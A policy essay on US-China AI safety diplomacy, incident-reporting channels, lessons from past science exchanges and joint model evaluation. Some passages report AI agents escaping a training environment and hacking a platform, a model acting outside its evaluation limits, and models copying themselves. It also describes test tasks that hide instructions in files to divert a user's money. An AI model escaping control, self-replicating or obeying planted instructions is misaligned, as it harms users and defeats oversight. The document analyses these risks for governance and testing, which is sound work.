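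Since then, China's decisions about which statements to sign have depended more on diplomacy than on any technical view. At the Seoul summit in May 2024, the Chinese delegation did not sign the ministers' statement, although the Chinese company Zhipu signed voluntary safety commitments. In Paris in February 2025, China signed the closing declaration, while the United States and Britain refused.

The official US-China track began in November 2023, when Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met near San Francisco and agreed to hold talks on AI, according to a chronology from Fudan University. Their officials met in Geneva in May 2024. The United States sent technical experts, led by Tarun Chhabra of the White House and Seth Center of the State Department, while China sent political and foreign policy officials. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* calls this a mismatch.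 Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* suggests that the delegations differed because Beijing apparently saw the talks as a way to steady the whole relationship, much like the earlier climate dialogues, while Washington approached them as a matter of national security and technology.

The two sides issued no joint statement in Geneva and held no second round of talks. The Americans said after the meeting that they had raised China's misuse of AI, and the Chinese said they had objected to American restrictions on their industry.

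Biden and Xi reached one agreement before Biden left office, affirming in Lima in November 2024 that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American group that fears advanced AI could cause human extinction, cites the agreement in *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026). The statement was easy to make because neither government wanted a machine to decide whether to use nuclear weapons. It included no means of checking compliance and left open how far AI may shape the warnings and advice that reach a leader who has minutes to decide.

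### The September 2026 agreement

Donald Trump and Xi revived the official talks during Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026, when they agreed that their governments should hold a dialogue on AI (Xinhua, *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI*, 2026). Worry had been growing in both capitals since April, when Anthropic released Mythos, a model better able to carry out cyberattacks than any before it.

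On 20 September, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met China's vice premier, He Lifeng, in New York. Bessent proposed that each government notify the other of AI incidents that could threaten national security, according to *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026). The negotiators kept chip export controls out of the discussion (Stanciuc, 2026, *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*).

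This was the two countries' first AI dialogue since Trump returned to office, as Chen (2026) had correctly described it in *US, China gear up for mid-September AI safety dialogue*. Some journalists, including Roytburg (2026) in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, called it the countries' first AI dialogue, although they had met in Geneva more than two years earlier. China's commerce ministry may have added to the confusion by announcing a "first dialogue" on AI, meaning the first within the two countries' trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). The error matters because it hides that an earlier attempt lapsed after a single meeting.

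Xi's state visit to Washington ended a few days later with an agreement that each government published in its own words. *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) quotes the American text, and *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (Xinhua, 2026) gives the Chinese one.

| | White House text | Chinese text |
|---|---|---|
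| Name | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Purpose | Exchange views on risks and benefits of SI | Exchange views on risks and benefits of AI |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Channel | For "SI incidents" | For "AI incidents" |
| Definition of an incident | None | None |

The two versions are otherwise nearly identical, which suggests that officials negotiated the wording together. The White House also announced that both leaders had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term, but the Chinese text uses "AI" throughout. The difference may be just a matter of taste, but it could cause trouble when officials have to decide what to report. A badly designed program that disrupts a stock exchange is plainly an AI incident, but it might not count as an "SI incident" if that term covers only the most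 advanced models.

The governments also disagree about where the talks should lead. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, warned that the talks "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". Guo Jiakun, a spokesman for China's foreign ministry, said two days after the agreement that China wanted the United Nations to be the main channel for governing AI, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026). Engineers could still exchange testing methods, but the dispute makes anything like a joint institution less likely.

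### November in Shenzhen

The Straits Times reported that Bessent told an audience in New York on 10 November that, besides the exchange on testing methods, the coming meeting in Shenzhen would advance the dialogue and help to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". A week later, the governments had still not announced a date for the exchange, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). China's public summary of the agreement did not list model testing or human authority over models, both of which Bessent expected to discuss.

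Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. They agreed to establish "minimum guardrails" for AI but gave no details, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). The next day, Bessent told CNBC that the leaders had also agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI, and that no major operation should begin without them (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). This goes well beyond the Lima statement, which concerned only nuclear weapons. But more than a week later, neither side had explained how the agreement would work, according to Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026).

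By early December, neither government appeared to have confirmed that the promised November exchange took place. Officials may have met privately, or they may count the presidents' own conversation about guardrails as the exchange. That conversation would fall far short of what Bessent had led people to expect, which was testers comparing methods. The leaders are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

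### Would the incident channel work?

There is no public sign that the incident channel is operating either. The governments have not said who would staff it, which incidents they would report or what should happen after an alert. EconoTimes cites Christopher LaRoche, a writer for the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, who fears that without shared criteria one country could mistake a technical accident for an attack.

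Incidents in the summer of 2026 show what an alert might cover. In July, a group of OpenAI's agents broke out of their training environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Testers also found a model from the Chinese company Moonshot acting outside the limits of its evaluation, according to the German Marshall Fund's *A Small Opening for Global AI Safety* (2026).

Suppose a Chinese company's agent escaped from a test in the same way and broke into an American hospital's computers. The hospital would see an intrusion from China. A quick message from the Chinese government saying that a company had lost control of its agent could stop the US government from treating the intrusion as a government operation. But a government that had ordered the attack would want to send the same message. The message would therefore have to include details that American investigators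 could check, such as when the agent escaped, which addresses it used and what its instructions were. Officials would need to agree beforehand on which details to include.

Sun Chenghao, a researcher at Tsinghua University, told Lim and Kok that such a mechanism requires the two sides to accept that they share vulnerabilities, but does not require strategic trust. In China Daily's *Experts see scope for China-US cooperation on AI risks* (2026), he adds that they should name the responsible departments, decide which incidents need notification, and bring officials and technical experts together regularly. He was still making these modest requests just before the agreement, which shows how little the negotiators had settled. Manoj Harjani, a researcher in Singapore, points out that the plan also leaves out private companies. Companies will usually hear of an escaped agent first, as local officials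 did with SARS, so governments will have little to share through the channel unless each country makes its developers report quickly.

Godek and Elmgren, in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, recommend copying the two countries' Military Maritime Consultative Agreement, under which officers meet regularly to discuss safety at sea and in the air. They think such dialogues last when meetings are routine, the subject is narrow and both sides gain something practical. The maritime talks are a sensible model, but China suspended them and other military dialogues over Taiwan in 2022, and they resumed only in 2024. A regular schedule evidently makes talks easier to restart but does not protect them from a crisis, when an incident channel would matter most.

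### Who speaks for China

China's foreign ministry led its side in Geneva, but He Lifeng, who runs economic policy, led it in 2026. The National Security Council and the State Department led the American side in Geneva, and the Treasury led it in 2026. Bessent and He Lifeng have direct access to their presidents, which probably helped them reach an agreement within days. But their teams don't test models, and they also bargain over tariffs and soybeans, so an AI dialogue they lead could easily become part of a trade dispute.

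Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* (2026) argues that leaders' approval alone creates "a channel rather than a process". Somebody also has to evaluate models, set thresholds and authorise what comes next. In the United States, the natural candidate is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Commerce Department. Britain has its AI Security Institute, the renamed AI Safety Institute. Foreigners find it harder to know whom to call in China, where three organisations fill different parts of the role:

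- The China AI Safety and Development Association, which its members presented at the Paris summit in February 2025, is the body China puts forward as its counterpart to foreign AI safety institutes. It is a coalition of existing institutions, including Tsinghua University and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, and has mostly represented Chinese experts abroad.
- Shanghai AI Laboratory is a large research centre with government backing. It builds models and also tests them. In 2025 it published an evaluation of leading models for dangers such as help with cyberattacks and biological weapons, and judged that none had yet crossed its highest risk thresholds.
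- Concordia AI is an independent organisation in Beijing that studies AI safety, advises companies and arranges contacts between Chinese and foreign experts. It wrote a framework for managing the risks of advanced AI with Shanghai AI Laboratory, but it has no authority to commit the government to anything.

For technical work, Shanghai AI Laboratory is the most obvious partner because it has the models, the computing power and the testers. The association would be better placed to give a project official standing. But one of its members, the Beijing Academy, is on the US Entity List, so a cautious American university or government office might avoid the association.

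China was not among the ten founding members of the international network of government AI testing institutes, which first met in San Francisco in November 2024, and it does not appear to have joined since. China also did not take part in the second day at Bletchley. The network is the main place where governments practise joint evaluation, and it matters more than most diplomatic forums because its members have tested models together and compared how small differences in method changed the results.

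According to Roytburg, Beijing launched its own forum, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, in July 2026 with 29 countries, none of them a major Western democracy. Singapore may be the most useful bridge, since it belongs to the testing network and hosts meetings that Chinese researchers attend.

### What the scientists have agreed

Scientists started earlier and have met more often. The International Dialogues on AI Safety bring together senior researchers, including the Turing Award winners Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Andrew Yao, who works at Tsinghua. They first met in October 2023 at Ditchley Park, near Oxford, and later in Beijing, Venice and Shanghai. At the Beijing meeting in March 2024, they proposed "red lines" that no AI system should cross, such as copying or improving itself without explicit human approval, or helping anyone build weapons of mass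 destruction.

China also nominated an expert to the panel for the first International AI Safety Report, published in January 2025, as did 29 other countries. Britain commissioned the report after the Bletchley summit and provided its support staff, which makes it one of the more substantial results of China's invitation to the summit. Bengio chaired the report, which assessed existing evidence on what advanced AI can do, how it might cause harm and how well safeguards work. The Singapore Consensus covers what researchers should study next.

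Smaller unofficial meetings go into more detail. Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) and the Washington think tank Brookings have run a dialogue on AI and security since 2019. According to CISS's own account (2025), more than 30 participants at the 13th round, in Dubai in November 2025, discussed how to sort AI risks into tiers and what each side means by "loss of control". This is useful preparation for an incident channel, because an official who receives an alert about "loss of control" needs to know whether the sender means an agent that ignored one instruction or one that nobody can shut down.

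Broader dialogues have also covered AI. In October 2025, experts on the digital economy agreed that AI creates systemic risks "that no single country can address alone", according to their joint text, published by the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations (NCUSCR, 2026). MLex's *China-US Track 1.5 dialogue explores AI, trade cooperation* (2026) reports that in Beijing in August 2026, Chinese officials and American visitors discussed working together on AI. Such meetings are inexpensive, but their participants cannot commit either government, and the long series of unofficial nuclear talks shows that they may change little.

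These contacts have probably influenced what leaders say. Roytburg notes that Xi's call in Washington to keep AI "always under human control" closely echoed what Bengio and others had told the UN Security Council the day before. But Chinese leaders have used similar language for years, so the similarity is weak evidence that the scientists persuaded anyone.

### From red lines to measurements

The rule against self-copying shows how much remains to be done after scientists agree on a statement. In December 2024, researchers at Fudan University reported that two open-weight models had already broken this rule. The team gave each model software tools and told it to make a working copy of itself on the same computer system. Llama, from the American company Meta, succeeded in 5 of 10 attempts, and Qwen, from the Chinese company Alibaba, succeeded in 9.

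Four months later, Britain's AI Security Institute published its own test of self-replication and reached a calmer conclusion, that models did not yet pose a credible threat. It tested whether a model could spread in the outside world, which would require renting and paying for computers, stealing a copy of its own parameters and avoiding shutdown. Models could complete many of these steps but failed at others, such as passing the identity checks that cloud companies require.

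Both findings could be true because the teams measured different things, and both are dated now that models have become far more capable. But a policymaker in 2025 who wanted to know whether AI had crossed an internationally agreed red line would have got different answers from the Shanghai and London teams. The teams could have agreed on a common definition in a few weeks of joint work and run each other's tests on the same open-weight models, without needing a secret model or a government agreement.

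China has been the main source of foreign co-authors for American AI safety researchers since 2017, but this is not evidence of organised cooperation. Counts of co-authors usually depend on the institutions listed on a paper, so a Chinese doctoral student who spends a year in California and finishes an article after going home can add to the total. The count shows that the skills and personal ties exist, but not that anyone shared a closed model, an unpublished dangerous finding or an expensive set of tests.

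Some of the most prominent joint papers are also closer to the statements than to experiments. *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, which Bengio, Hinton, Yao and others published in *Science* in 2024, is an argument about research priorities and policy. *AI Alignment*, a long survey led by Peking University with co-authors in Britain and the United States, organises other people's results. It gave Chinese and Western students new to the field a shared overview, but it is a much smaller achievement than the Daya Bay measurement or the folic acid study.

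### Accusations of theft and the case against talks

Many in Washington think China enters such talks in bad faith. They worry that Beijing will use the talks to delay American action and learn about American models, while Chinese companies keep copying those models. On 8 September 2026, less than two weeks before Bessent met He, three American agencies including the National Security Agency accused six Chinese firms of "malicious campaigns" of distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's answers. The firms included DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, and the agencies thought the Chinese government probably knew. China called the accusation groundless.

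If the accusation is right, it weakens any argument that rests on the good faith of Chinese companies. It has less bearing on whether the governments should talk, because the firms allegedly obtained the answers by using American products, and cancelling a meeting between officials would not stop them. Distillation does complicate joint safety testing, because a competitor could train its own model on the thousands of answers to difficult questions that researchers collect as test data. Partners could reduce the risk by exchanging only scores and a small sample of answers.

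There is little sign so far that the talks have delayed American restrictions. Loosening the chip controls was one of Xi's main requests in September, according to Roytburg, yet the Commerce Department tightened them again three days before the Shenzhen meeting. Beijing, meanwhile, suspects that safety is a pretext for containment. ABC News' *A global AI safety strategy depends on US-China cooperation* (2026) describes the Chinese reaction in September when Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower development while also wanting to keep chips from China. The foreign ministry complained of "fearmongering", and the newspaper Global Times called the plan a "Cold War playbook". Chinese officials who share this suspicion have little reason to let foreigners examine their models.

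The German Marshall Fund objects on more practical grounds that recent engagement with China has brought little except frustration. The record since Geneva supports this. But the article favours talks because the two countries will need working channels when the dangers become harder to ignore. A commentary from CISS puts some of the blame on Beijing, which had not publicly set out a clear agenda for the renewed dialogue and so left the Americans to propose most of the topics.

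Former American officials reply to the sceptics that talks themselves provide intelligence. *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) quotes Jeannette Chu, who handled export controls at the US embassy in Beijing from 2005 to 2010, as saying that dialogue is "how we get visibility into where China is going", including its failures. American visitors' findings at Lop Nur support her claim.

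Chu also spoke of understanding China's vulnerabilities well enough to exploit them. A Chinese security official who read that remark would have good reason not to send the best engineers, and the Americans would learn much less, since what either side learns depends heavily on who attends. Treasury officials are unlikely to find out how Chinese laboratories test their models by talking to trade negotiators. People who run such tests in Shanghai could tell an American counterpart a good deal in an afternoon, and would expect to hear something useful in return.

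## What the cases have in common and where they differ

| Case | What it delivered | What each side disclosed | Who paid and who gained | How partners built trust | What ended or narrowed it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear laboratories | Security demonstrations, secured radioactive sources, a training centre | US: security equipment and methods. China: nuclear sites and material | Each paid its own costs. China got better security, the US a view of China's weapons complex | Visits between scientists from 1978 | An espionage scandal in 1999, though civilian work continued |
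| Clean energy center | 15 products by 2015, few joint inventions | Test and cost data, rarely existing intellectual property | Costs split evenly. US firms got access to the Chinese market, China more efficient buildings | Contracts on who owned inventions | No third phase after about 2021 |
| Disease work | Proof that folic acid prevents birth defects, an influenza network | Patient data, viruses and genetic sequences, until China withheld some | China paid for most of the influenza network, the US for training and some virus research. Both gained | Long postings in each other's institutes | US staff cuts, missing samples and records, COVID-19 |
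| Daya Bay | The most precise measurement of theta-13 | Detector technology, data and analysis | China paid somewhat more. Both gained | Earlier work on colliders, checks by several teams | Met its goals in 2020, but most US groups stayed out of its successor |
| British funds | Seasonal rainfall forecasts, crop sensors | China: climate data. Britain: forecasts | Matched funding. Both gained | Paired lead scientists | Newton Fund closed, and ministers limited new work to four fields |
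| AI contacts | Joint statements, an incident channel on paper | Opinions and published research | Little spent so far. Both gained some shared vocabulary | Repeated meetings of scientists | Official talks lapsed after one meeting in 2024 and resumed in 2026 |

The table leaves out some large differences within each case. The disease row, for example, covers both a folic acid study that saved lives and a Wuhan grant that ended in a funding ban. The table still suggests five patterns, each with at least one important exception.

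### Harmless subjects and public results

Work tended to last where the partners published their results and the subject had little military value, as with neutrinos, birth defects and monsoon rain. *Finding Safe Zones for Science*, in Issues in Science and Technology, builds a planning method on this idea, sorting subjects by how much both countries would gain from working together and how much political trouble the work could cause. It places neutrino research among the safest. But nearly all the American groups stayed out of JUNO, even though it studies the same harmless particles as Daya Bay.

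Some sensitive work has also lasted. The International Space Station depends on technology with obvious military uses. Roach points out in *From Russia With Love* that Americans and Russians kept running it together after Russia invaded Crimea in 2014 and Ukraine in 2022. Each country needed capabilities that the other had contributed, and would have lost them by leaving.

American and Soviet scientists are another exception. In February 1980 the US National Academy of Sciences suspended joint symposia with its Soviet counterpart because Moscow had sent the physicist and dissident Andrei Sakharov into internal exile. The suspension lasted until 1985. The academy exempted a new series of closed talks on nuclear arms because it considered them important, according to the National Research Council's *Scientists, Engineers, and Track-Two Diplomacy* (2004). The two academies had held 30 of these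 meetings by 2004. Although the meetings involved discussion rather than joint experiments, their military importance was a reason to continue them.

### Property and contracts

Despite careful contracts, American partners in the clean energy center rarely shared intellectual property they already owned, except for data such as battery test results.

A member of the Center's panel of legal experts told GAO that the risk to intellectual property grows as a technology gets closer to the market, because companies have invested more in it. Two participants in the buildings research thought they could demonstrate their products in China without sharing intellectual property, for instance by using technology that protects software. Companies therefore seem to have cared more about what a competitor could do with the information than about the contract's wording.

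### Personal ties

Friendships helped to start several programmes but did not protect them. Yang Fujia's contacts at Los Alamos, for example, could not save the laboratory exchanges in 1999. The British climate partnership did not grow out of friendships, since few of its scientists had met before the two governments paid them to work together.

Some friendships outlasted a political break and kept people in contact, but they could not bring back the official programme. John Lewis, a Stanford political scientist who wrote a history of China's bomb programme, stayed on good terms with Chinese nuclear organisations after the Cox Report. His contacts helped Hecker arrange his January 2004 meeting with Hu Side. *Technical Cooperation on Nuclear Risk Reduction with China* (Brandt and Hecker, 2023) describes Stanford's technical work with Chinese nuclear experts from 2014 to 2020.

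American and Soviet scientists also kept making individual visits during the Sakharov dispute, because the US academy let each scientist decide whether to go. Budget cuts did more damage to the academies' exchanges, which fell from 167 person-months a year in each direction in the mid-1970s to 50 in the early 1980s, after the US National Science Foundation lost funding.

The contest essay *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation* (China Focus, 2026) argues that AI has followed a similar course, with research cooperation growing while policy cooperation broke down. Its examples include expert dialogues and a glossary of AI terms, which are evidence that specialists kept talking, but not that they ran experiments together.

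### Accusations from outside

The Cox Report led to the end of the laboratory exchanges even though elaborate controls had been in place from the start, according to *Cox report and the US-China arms control technical exchange program*, a Lawrence Livermore paper. Other programmes survived accusations, including the clean energy center, which continued into a second phase after the complaints that led to GAO's audit.

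The Soviet exchanges faced more serious charges. In the early 1980s officials, mostly in the Defense Department, wanted to cut off scientific cooperation because Moscow was using every available means to acquire military technology. A panel appointed by the US academy and led by Dale Corson of Cornell University reported in 1982 that the Soviet Union had obtained a great deal of American technology useful to its military, but that universities and open science accounted for an insignificant part of the problem. It also acknowledged that Moscow had sometimes told exchange visitors to gather information outside their agreed fields. The panel was not fully independent, because the academy ran the exchanges, but its admission about the visitors makes its defence of open science more credible.

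In both cases, somebody assessed the programme publicly before anyone cancelled it, but Admiral Jeremiah's panel reported after China had pulled back. An earlier review might not have saved the exchanges, because the allegations concerned nuclear warheads, but it would have given their supporters something to cite.

Similar accusations have returned. The Washington Times (2025) describes a 120-page report on research links between the US Energy Department and Chinese institutions, including the weapons academy. The investigators believed that the joint work had helped China develop strategic weapons. Hecker thinks the report sounds alarmingly like Cox's, but it is more specific about the research it criticises. It cites a professor at Stanford and its accelerator laboratory who held a post with a subsidiary of the academy. The post is a legitimate concern, but it does not establish that anything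 useful for weapons was passed on.

### Civilian institutes

After 1999, China's civilian nuclear institutes resumed work with the American laboratories, but its weapons academy did not. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission never stopped cooperating with China on civilian nuclear power, and one of its commissioners visited the country in the spring of 2001.

Civilian status did not protect this work permanently. NTI (2026), an American non-profit, reports that competition between the two countries has derailed official engagement on nuclear security. In July 2026, NTI helped host unofficial talks at the training centre near Beijing that the two governments had opened together ten years earlier.

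The Chinese weapons academy was never completely cut off either. After the Cox Report, its scientists still met American professors, but not staff from the American weapons laboratories. Continued contact therefore depended on who employed the Americans as well as on the kind of Chinese institute. A university may be able to maintain contact on AI when a government testing institute cannot, but it will usually have less access to the most advanced models.

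### How AI differs from the earlier subjects

Governments owned the nuclear laboratories and could decide what visitors saw, whereas private companies control access to the strongest AI models. The clean energy center is therefore the closest precedent. It is not encouraging, because companies there were most cautious about technology that was nearly ready to sell, and an AI company may start selling a model soon after training it.

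Safety is also harder to separate from capability in AI, since some safety methods make a model more useful. RAND compares this with a car's seatbelts and brakes, which can let people drive faster. Bucknall and colleagues distinguish joint work that makes everyone's models more capable from joint work that helps one rival catch up. An American official might accept a small improvement for everybody but reject a project that gave Chinese developers a technique only American companies had.

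Joint work could also reveal secrets unrelated to AI. For example, researchers might need to know a great deal about a country's digital infrastructure to estimate how much damage AI-assisted cyberattacks could do to it. Some AI safety research is therefore more like the computational and shock-wave physics that Washington kept out of the nuclear exchanges than the alarms and accounting methods it allowed. Other topics, such as confirming how much computing power a developer has used, overlap less with these secrets.

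In many of the older programmes, China was learning from its partners. In 1981 Vice Premier Fang Yi asked Louis Rosen, who ran the accelerator at Los Alamos, how China could catch up in science. Rosen advised him to send hundreds of China's brightest young scientists abroad every year, for at least a year each. By 1996 China had conducted only about 45 nuclear tests, compared with 1,054 by the United States and 715 by the Soviet Union. Hecker writes that the Americans worked with Russian weapons scientists as peers, but that the Chinese would clearly have had more to learn.

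China is nearly America's equal in AI, so its leading companies need little basic training and would expect something of similar value in return. That might remove the old complaint about unequal benefits. In 1977 a panel under Carl Kaysen of Princeton University found the Soviet exchanges worthwhile but thought American scientists had probably taught more than they learned. The Heritage Foundation's *U.S.-Soviet Academic Exchanges No Longer Should Favor Moscow* (1986) still complained that the benefits were unequal. A nearly equal partner can contribute more, but can also use a borrowed idea sooner.

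The gap between the two countries may be wider in safety research than in building models. Bucknall and colleagues reported in 2025 that most AI safety research was done by American researchers without foreign co-authors. If that is still true, China could have more to gain from joint safety work than its strong models suggest, and Americans would have more reason to ask what they would get from it.

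The pace of AI may be the hardest difference to deal with. The folic acid partners took eight years to reach an agreement, and the Daya Bay physicists took about as long to go from looking for a site to collecting data. Even the clean energy center took nearly two years to settle its first Technology Management Plan. An AI project that started this slowly would probably be studying models that few people still used.

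In the influenza case, China CDC could identify H7N9 quickly because its laboratories and trained staff were already in place. AI researchers could likewise agree on methods and legal terms in advance, then apply them to whichever models are current. They would still have to update the methods often, since a new model may behave in ways that an old test does not measure.

### The limits of six cases

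Six cases is a small sample, and they are known because people wrote about them. Projects that officials refused at the start, or that researchers quietly abandoned, leave much less evidence, so the cases probably make joint research look easier to start than it is. They may also make scandals look more common than they are, because a spying investigation attracts more attention than a routine final report.

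The cases are also not independent of each other. Relations between the United States and China worsened sharply after 2017, which affected particle physics, disease work and clean energy at about the same time. The three failures may therefore largely have had one cause, though they look separate. Including Britain helps a little because its relations with China followed a different course, but British ministers also became more worried about security.

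We also cannot know what would have happened without these programmes. Daya Bay allows a rough comparison, because rival experiments would have measured theta-13 anyway, though less precisely. No such comparison exists for nuclear security, where the International Atomic Energy Agency was helping China at the same time as the Americans.

A more thorough evaluation might not settle the question either. Catherine Ailes and Arthur Pardee wrote a 368-page book on the 1972 US-Soviet science agreement, which led to 11 working groups. In his review of the book, *Science, Technology and Superpowers*, Carey still asked whether the glass was half full or half empty. As with the clean energy center, the answer depended partly on what people had hoped for at the start.

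Past cases are most useful for testing sweeping claims, because a single exception can refute one. The shared battery data, for example, disprove the claim that companies will never give a Chinese competitor anything useful. But nobody can calculate from six programmes how likely a new AI project is to succeed.

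## Joint evaluation of AI models

Government testers in Washington and London already evaluate Chinese AI models, and a network of government institutes has tested models together since 2024. No Chinese institute took part in that published work, but its methods are a useful guide to what a joint test with China would involve. Bucknall and colleagues, however, consider evaluation harder for rivals to share than verification or protocols.

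### Why evaluation is risky to share

Bucknall and colleagues judge joint safety research by four risks. It could advance AI capabilities everywhere, help a rival more than it helps the country sharing its work, expose secrets about other sensitive technology, or give a partner a chance to do harm.

Evaluation is unlikely to advance capabilities across the board, because measuring a model does not improve it. Developers may still compete to beat a difficult public test, which is harmful if the test measures skill at writing malware but could be useful if it measures honesty.

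A more serious worry is that joint evaluation could help the rival, mainly because elicitation methods can improve a model as well as measure it. A government that wanted a model with a dangerous skill could also use a reliable score for that skill to check whether its training was working.

Testers may expose secrets if they need restricted knowledge to write the questions or recognise a dangerous answer. The opportunity for harm depends mostly on how much access the teams give each other. Two teams can write questions together without using each other's computers, but a joint test may require them to give outsiders access to the testing systems, and perhaps to the model.

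Bucknall and colleagues think verification is easier than joint evaluation because the parties can agree beforehand which claims an inspector will check. Protocols, the written procedures for developing AI safely, mostly record what everyone already knows, whereas an evaluation may uncover something sensitive that nobody expected. But evaluation is a broad category, and a joint test of sycophancy is probably safer than sending verification inspectors into a data centre, where they could see how the owner guards it.

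### Six forms of joint work

The table ranks six forms of joint evaluation from least to most sensitive. Bucknall and colleagues do not rank the forms individually, but the order follows from the four risks they identify.

| Form | What each side discloses | Elicitation methods |
|---|---|---|
| Common definitions and reporting formats | Its terms, risk thresholds and idea of a complete test report | Testers state how much effort they made, but not their techniques |
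| Shared open test software | Code that anyone can read | Standard methods that are already public |
| Joint benchmarks on non-sensitive behaviour | Test items, scoring rules and views on how a model should behave | Ordinary prompts, which do little to improve a model |
| Parallel tests with exchanged scores | Scores, settings and the main prompts | Teams can keep their best techniques private, but their scores become harder to compare |
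| Access to each other's unreleased models | A model's abilities before competitors know them | The host can record the visitors' prompts and copy their techniques |
| Joint tests of weapons-related or cyber skills | Attack methods, expert knowledge and gaps in safeguards | The most valuable techniques, because testers are looking for a model's maximum ability |

Risk increases most when the teams gain access to unreleased models. Before that stage, both teams can work on their own computers with models that anyone can download. Brookings recommends about the same limit, with the two sides exchanging technical best practices but not discussing access to American models.

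Some Chinese experts also want to start small. The newsletter aisafetychina reports that one called a sweeping framework for cooperation "unrealistic" and proposed narrower work, including technical exchanges on evaluation and discussions of terminology.

### Definitions and test software

American and Chinese documents already describe many AI risks in similar terms. *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) compared 44 policy and company documents from the two countries in their original languages and found at least moderate agreement on every major category of risk except privacy. For instance, both countries want developers to tell users more about how a system works.

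The documents date from April 2024 or earlier, and Trump has since rescinded one of them, a Biden order on AI. Saad Siddiqui also co-led the Bucknall paper, so the two studies are not fully independent. Agreeing that reliability matters is much easier than agreeing on whether a particular answer is a failure. When government institutes tested AI agents together in 2025, their staff disagreed over whether an agent may send someone's personal data to a doctor without removing the name. A few dozen borderline cases like this would help American and Chinese testers more than another general statement.

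A reporting format would also be easy to share. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) already publishes most of what a format would need, including the model version, settings, agent software and margin of error. A Chinese laboratory could adopt the same headings without permission. NIST, the American standards agency that houses the center, is asking for public comments until February 2027 on a draft guide to measuring "uplift", meaning how much AI helps a person do something. Chinese testers could learn a good deal from such drafts even if the two governments never met.

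Two well-known software tools for testing AI models are Inspect, from Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), and Singapore's Project Moonshot, which is unrelated to the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Bucknall and colleagues warn that a partner could tamper with shared infrastructure. If the test software is open, each team can read the code and run its own copy on a computer not connected to the other team's.

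### What the government institutes learned

The International Network of AI Safety Institutes held its first joint exercise in October and November 2024. American, British and Singaporean teams each tested Meta's Llama 3.1 405B on school mathematics, reading comprehension and general knowledge in 14 languages. The teams knew at least two of the tests had become too easy to distinguish good models, but they wanted practice working together. Their experts met every week and recorded their choices. TechRepublic's *UK, US, EU Authorities Gather in San Francisco to Discuss AI Safety* reports that minor differences in method and the techniques used to optimise the model could change the results.

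Singapore, Japan and Britain led the second exercise, which the International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2025) presented in Paris. The exercise examined whether safety results change with the language of the test. The full account, *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026), covers languages including Mandarin, Cantonese, Telugu and Kiswahili. Neither China nor the United States took part.

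The third exercise also took place without either country. It tested agents, which are models that carry out tasks with software tools. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a British-led part on cyberattacks and a Singapore-led part on fraud and leaks of private information. The EU's AI Office was one of three members that ran the cyberattack tests, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025).

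For that part, the institutes prepared 156 tasks in each of nine languages. Some asked the agent to do something harmful, such as obtaining a fake passport. Others were harmless requests with a trap, such as a file containing a hidden instruction to send the user's money to a stranger. Singapore ran all the tasks on two models and sent the records to the other institutes, whose staff marked those in languages they knew. The institutes also had two other models mark the same records, to test whether software could replace human markers.

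The larger agent passed about 46 per cent of tasks on average and the smaller one about 23 per cent. These figures overstate how dangerous the agents were, because an agent could also fail through incompetence. In English, for example, agents could not complete about 30 per cent of the harmless tasks. Agents also failed when the translation changed a name in a task but not in the matching tool.

The two automated markers disagreed with the human markers on between 15 and 41 per cent of tasks, depending on the marker and the language. They were usually too lenient, but in Mandarin both were stricter than the humans. A Chinese institute would therefore have good reason to question a foreign automated score on a Mandarin safety test, and its staff could help correct it.

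The institutes ran each combination of model and language only once, and with 156 tasks, a difference of two percentage points is about three tasks. Seah and colleagues rightly concentrate on lessons about method. They identify the models only as A and B, and an American-Chinese exercise could do the same to avoid embarrassing a company on either side.

Two countries in the network can also continue a subject on their own. Singapore AISI and Korea AISI (2026) jointly evaluated how agents leak sensitive data during ordinary use, a problem they had noticed in the third exercise. An American and a Chinese team could work on a similar scale without waiting for China to join the network.

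### Two teams and one model

Suppose a team in Shanghai and a team in London each run 500 test items on the same open-weight model. Each item contains a false claim by a user, and the model fails if it agrees. The Shanghai team counts 50 failures (10 per cent), and the London team counts 70 (14 per cent).

If each team drew its items at random from the same large collection, chance alone could produce some difference. The standard error of the difference measures how large such chance differences tend to be:

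√(0.10 × 0.90 / 500 + 0.14 × 0.86 / 500) ≈ 0.021, or about 2.1 percentage points

A gap is statistically significant at the usual 5 per cent level if it is at least 1.96 standard errors. The standard error before rounding is 2.05 points, so the gap would have to be at least 4.02 points, and the actual gap of 4 points is just below that. The teams may still disagree, because the data are compatible with a true gap of anywhere from about zero to 8 points.

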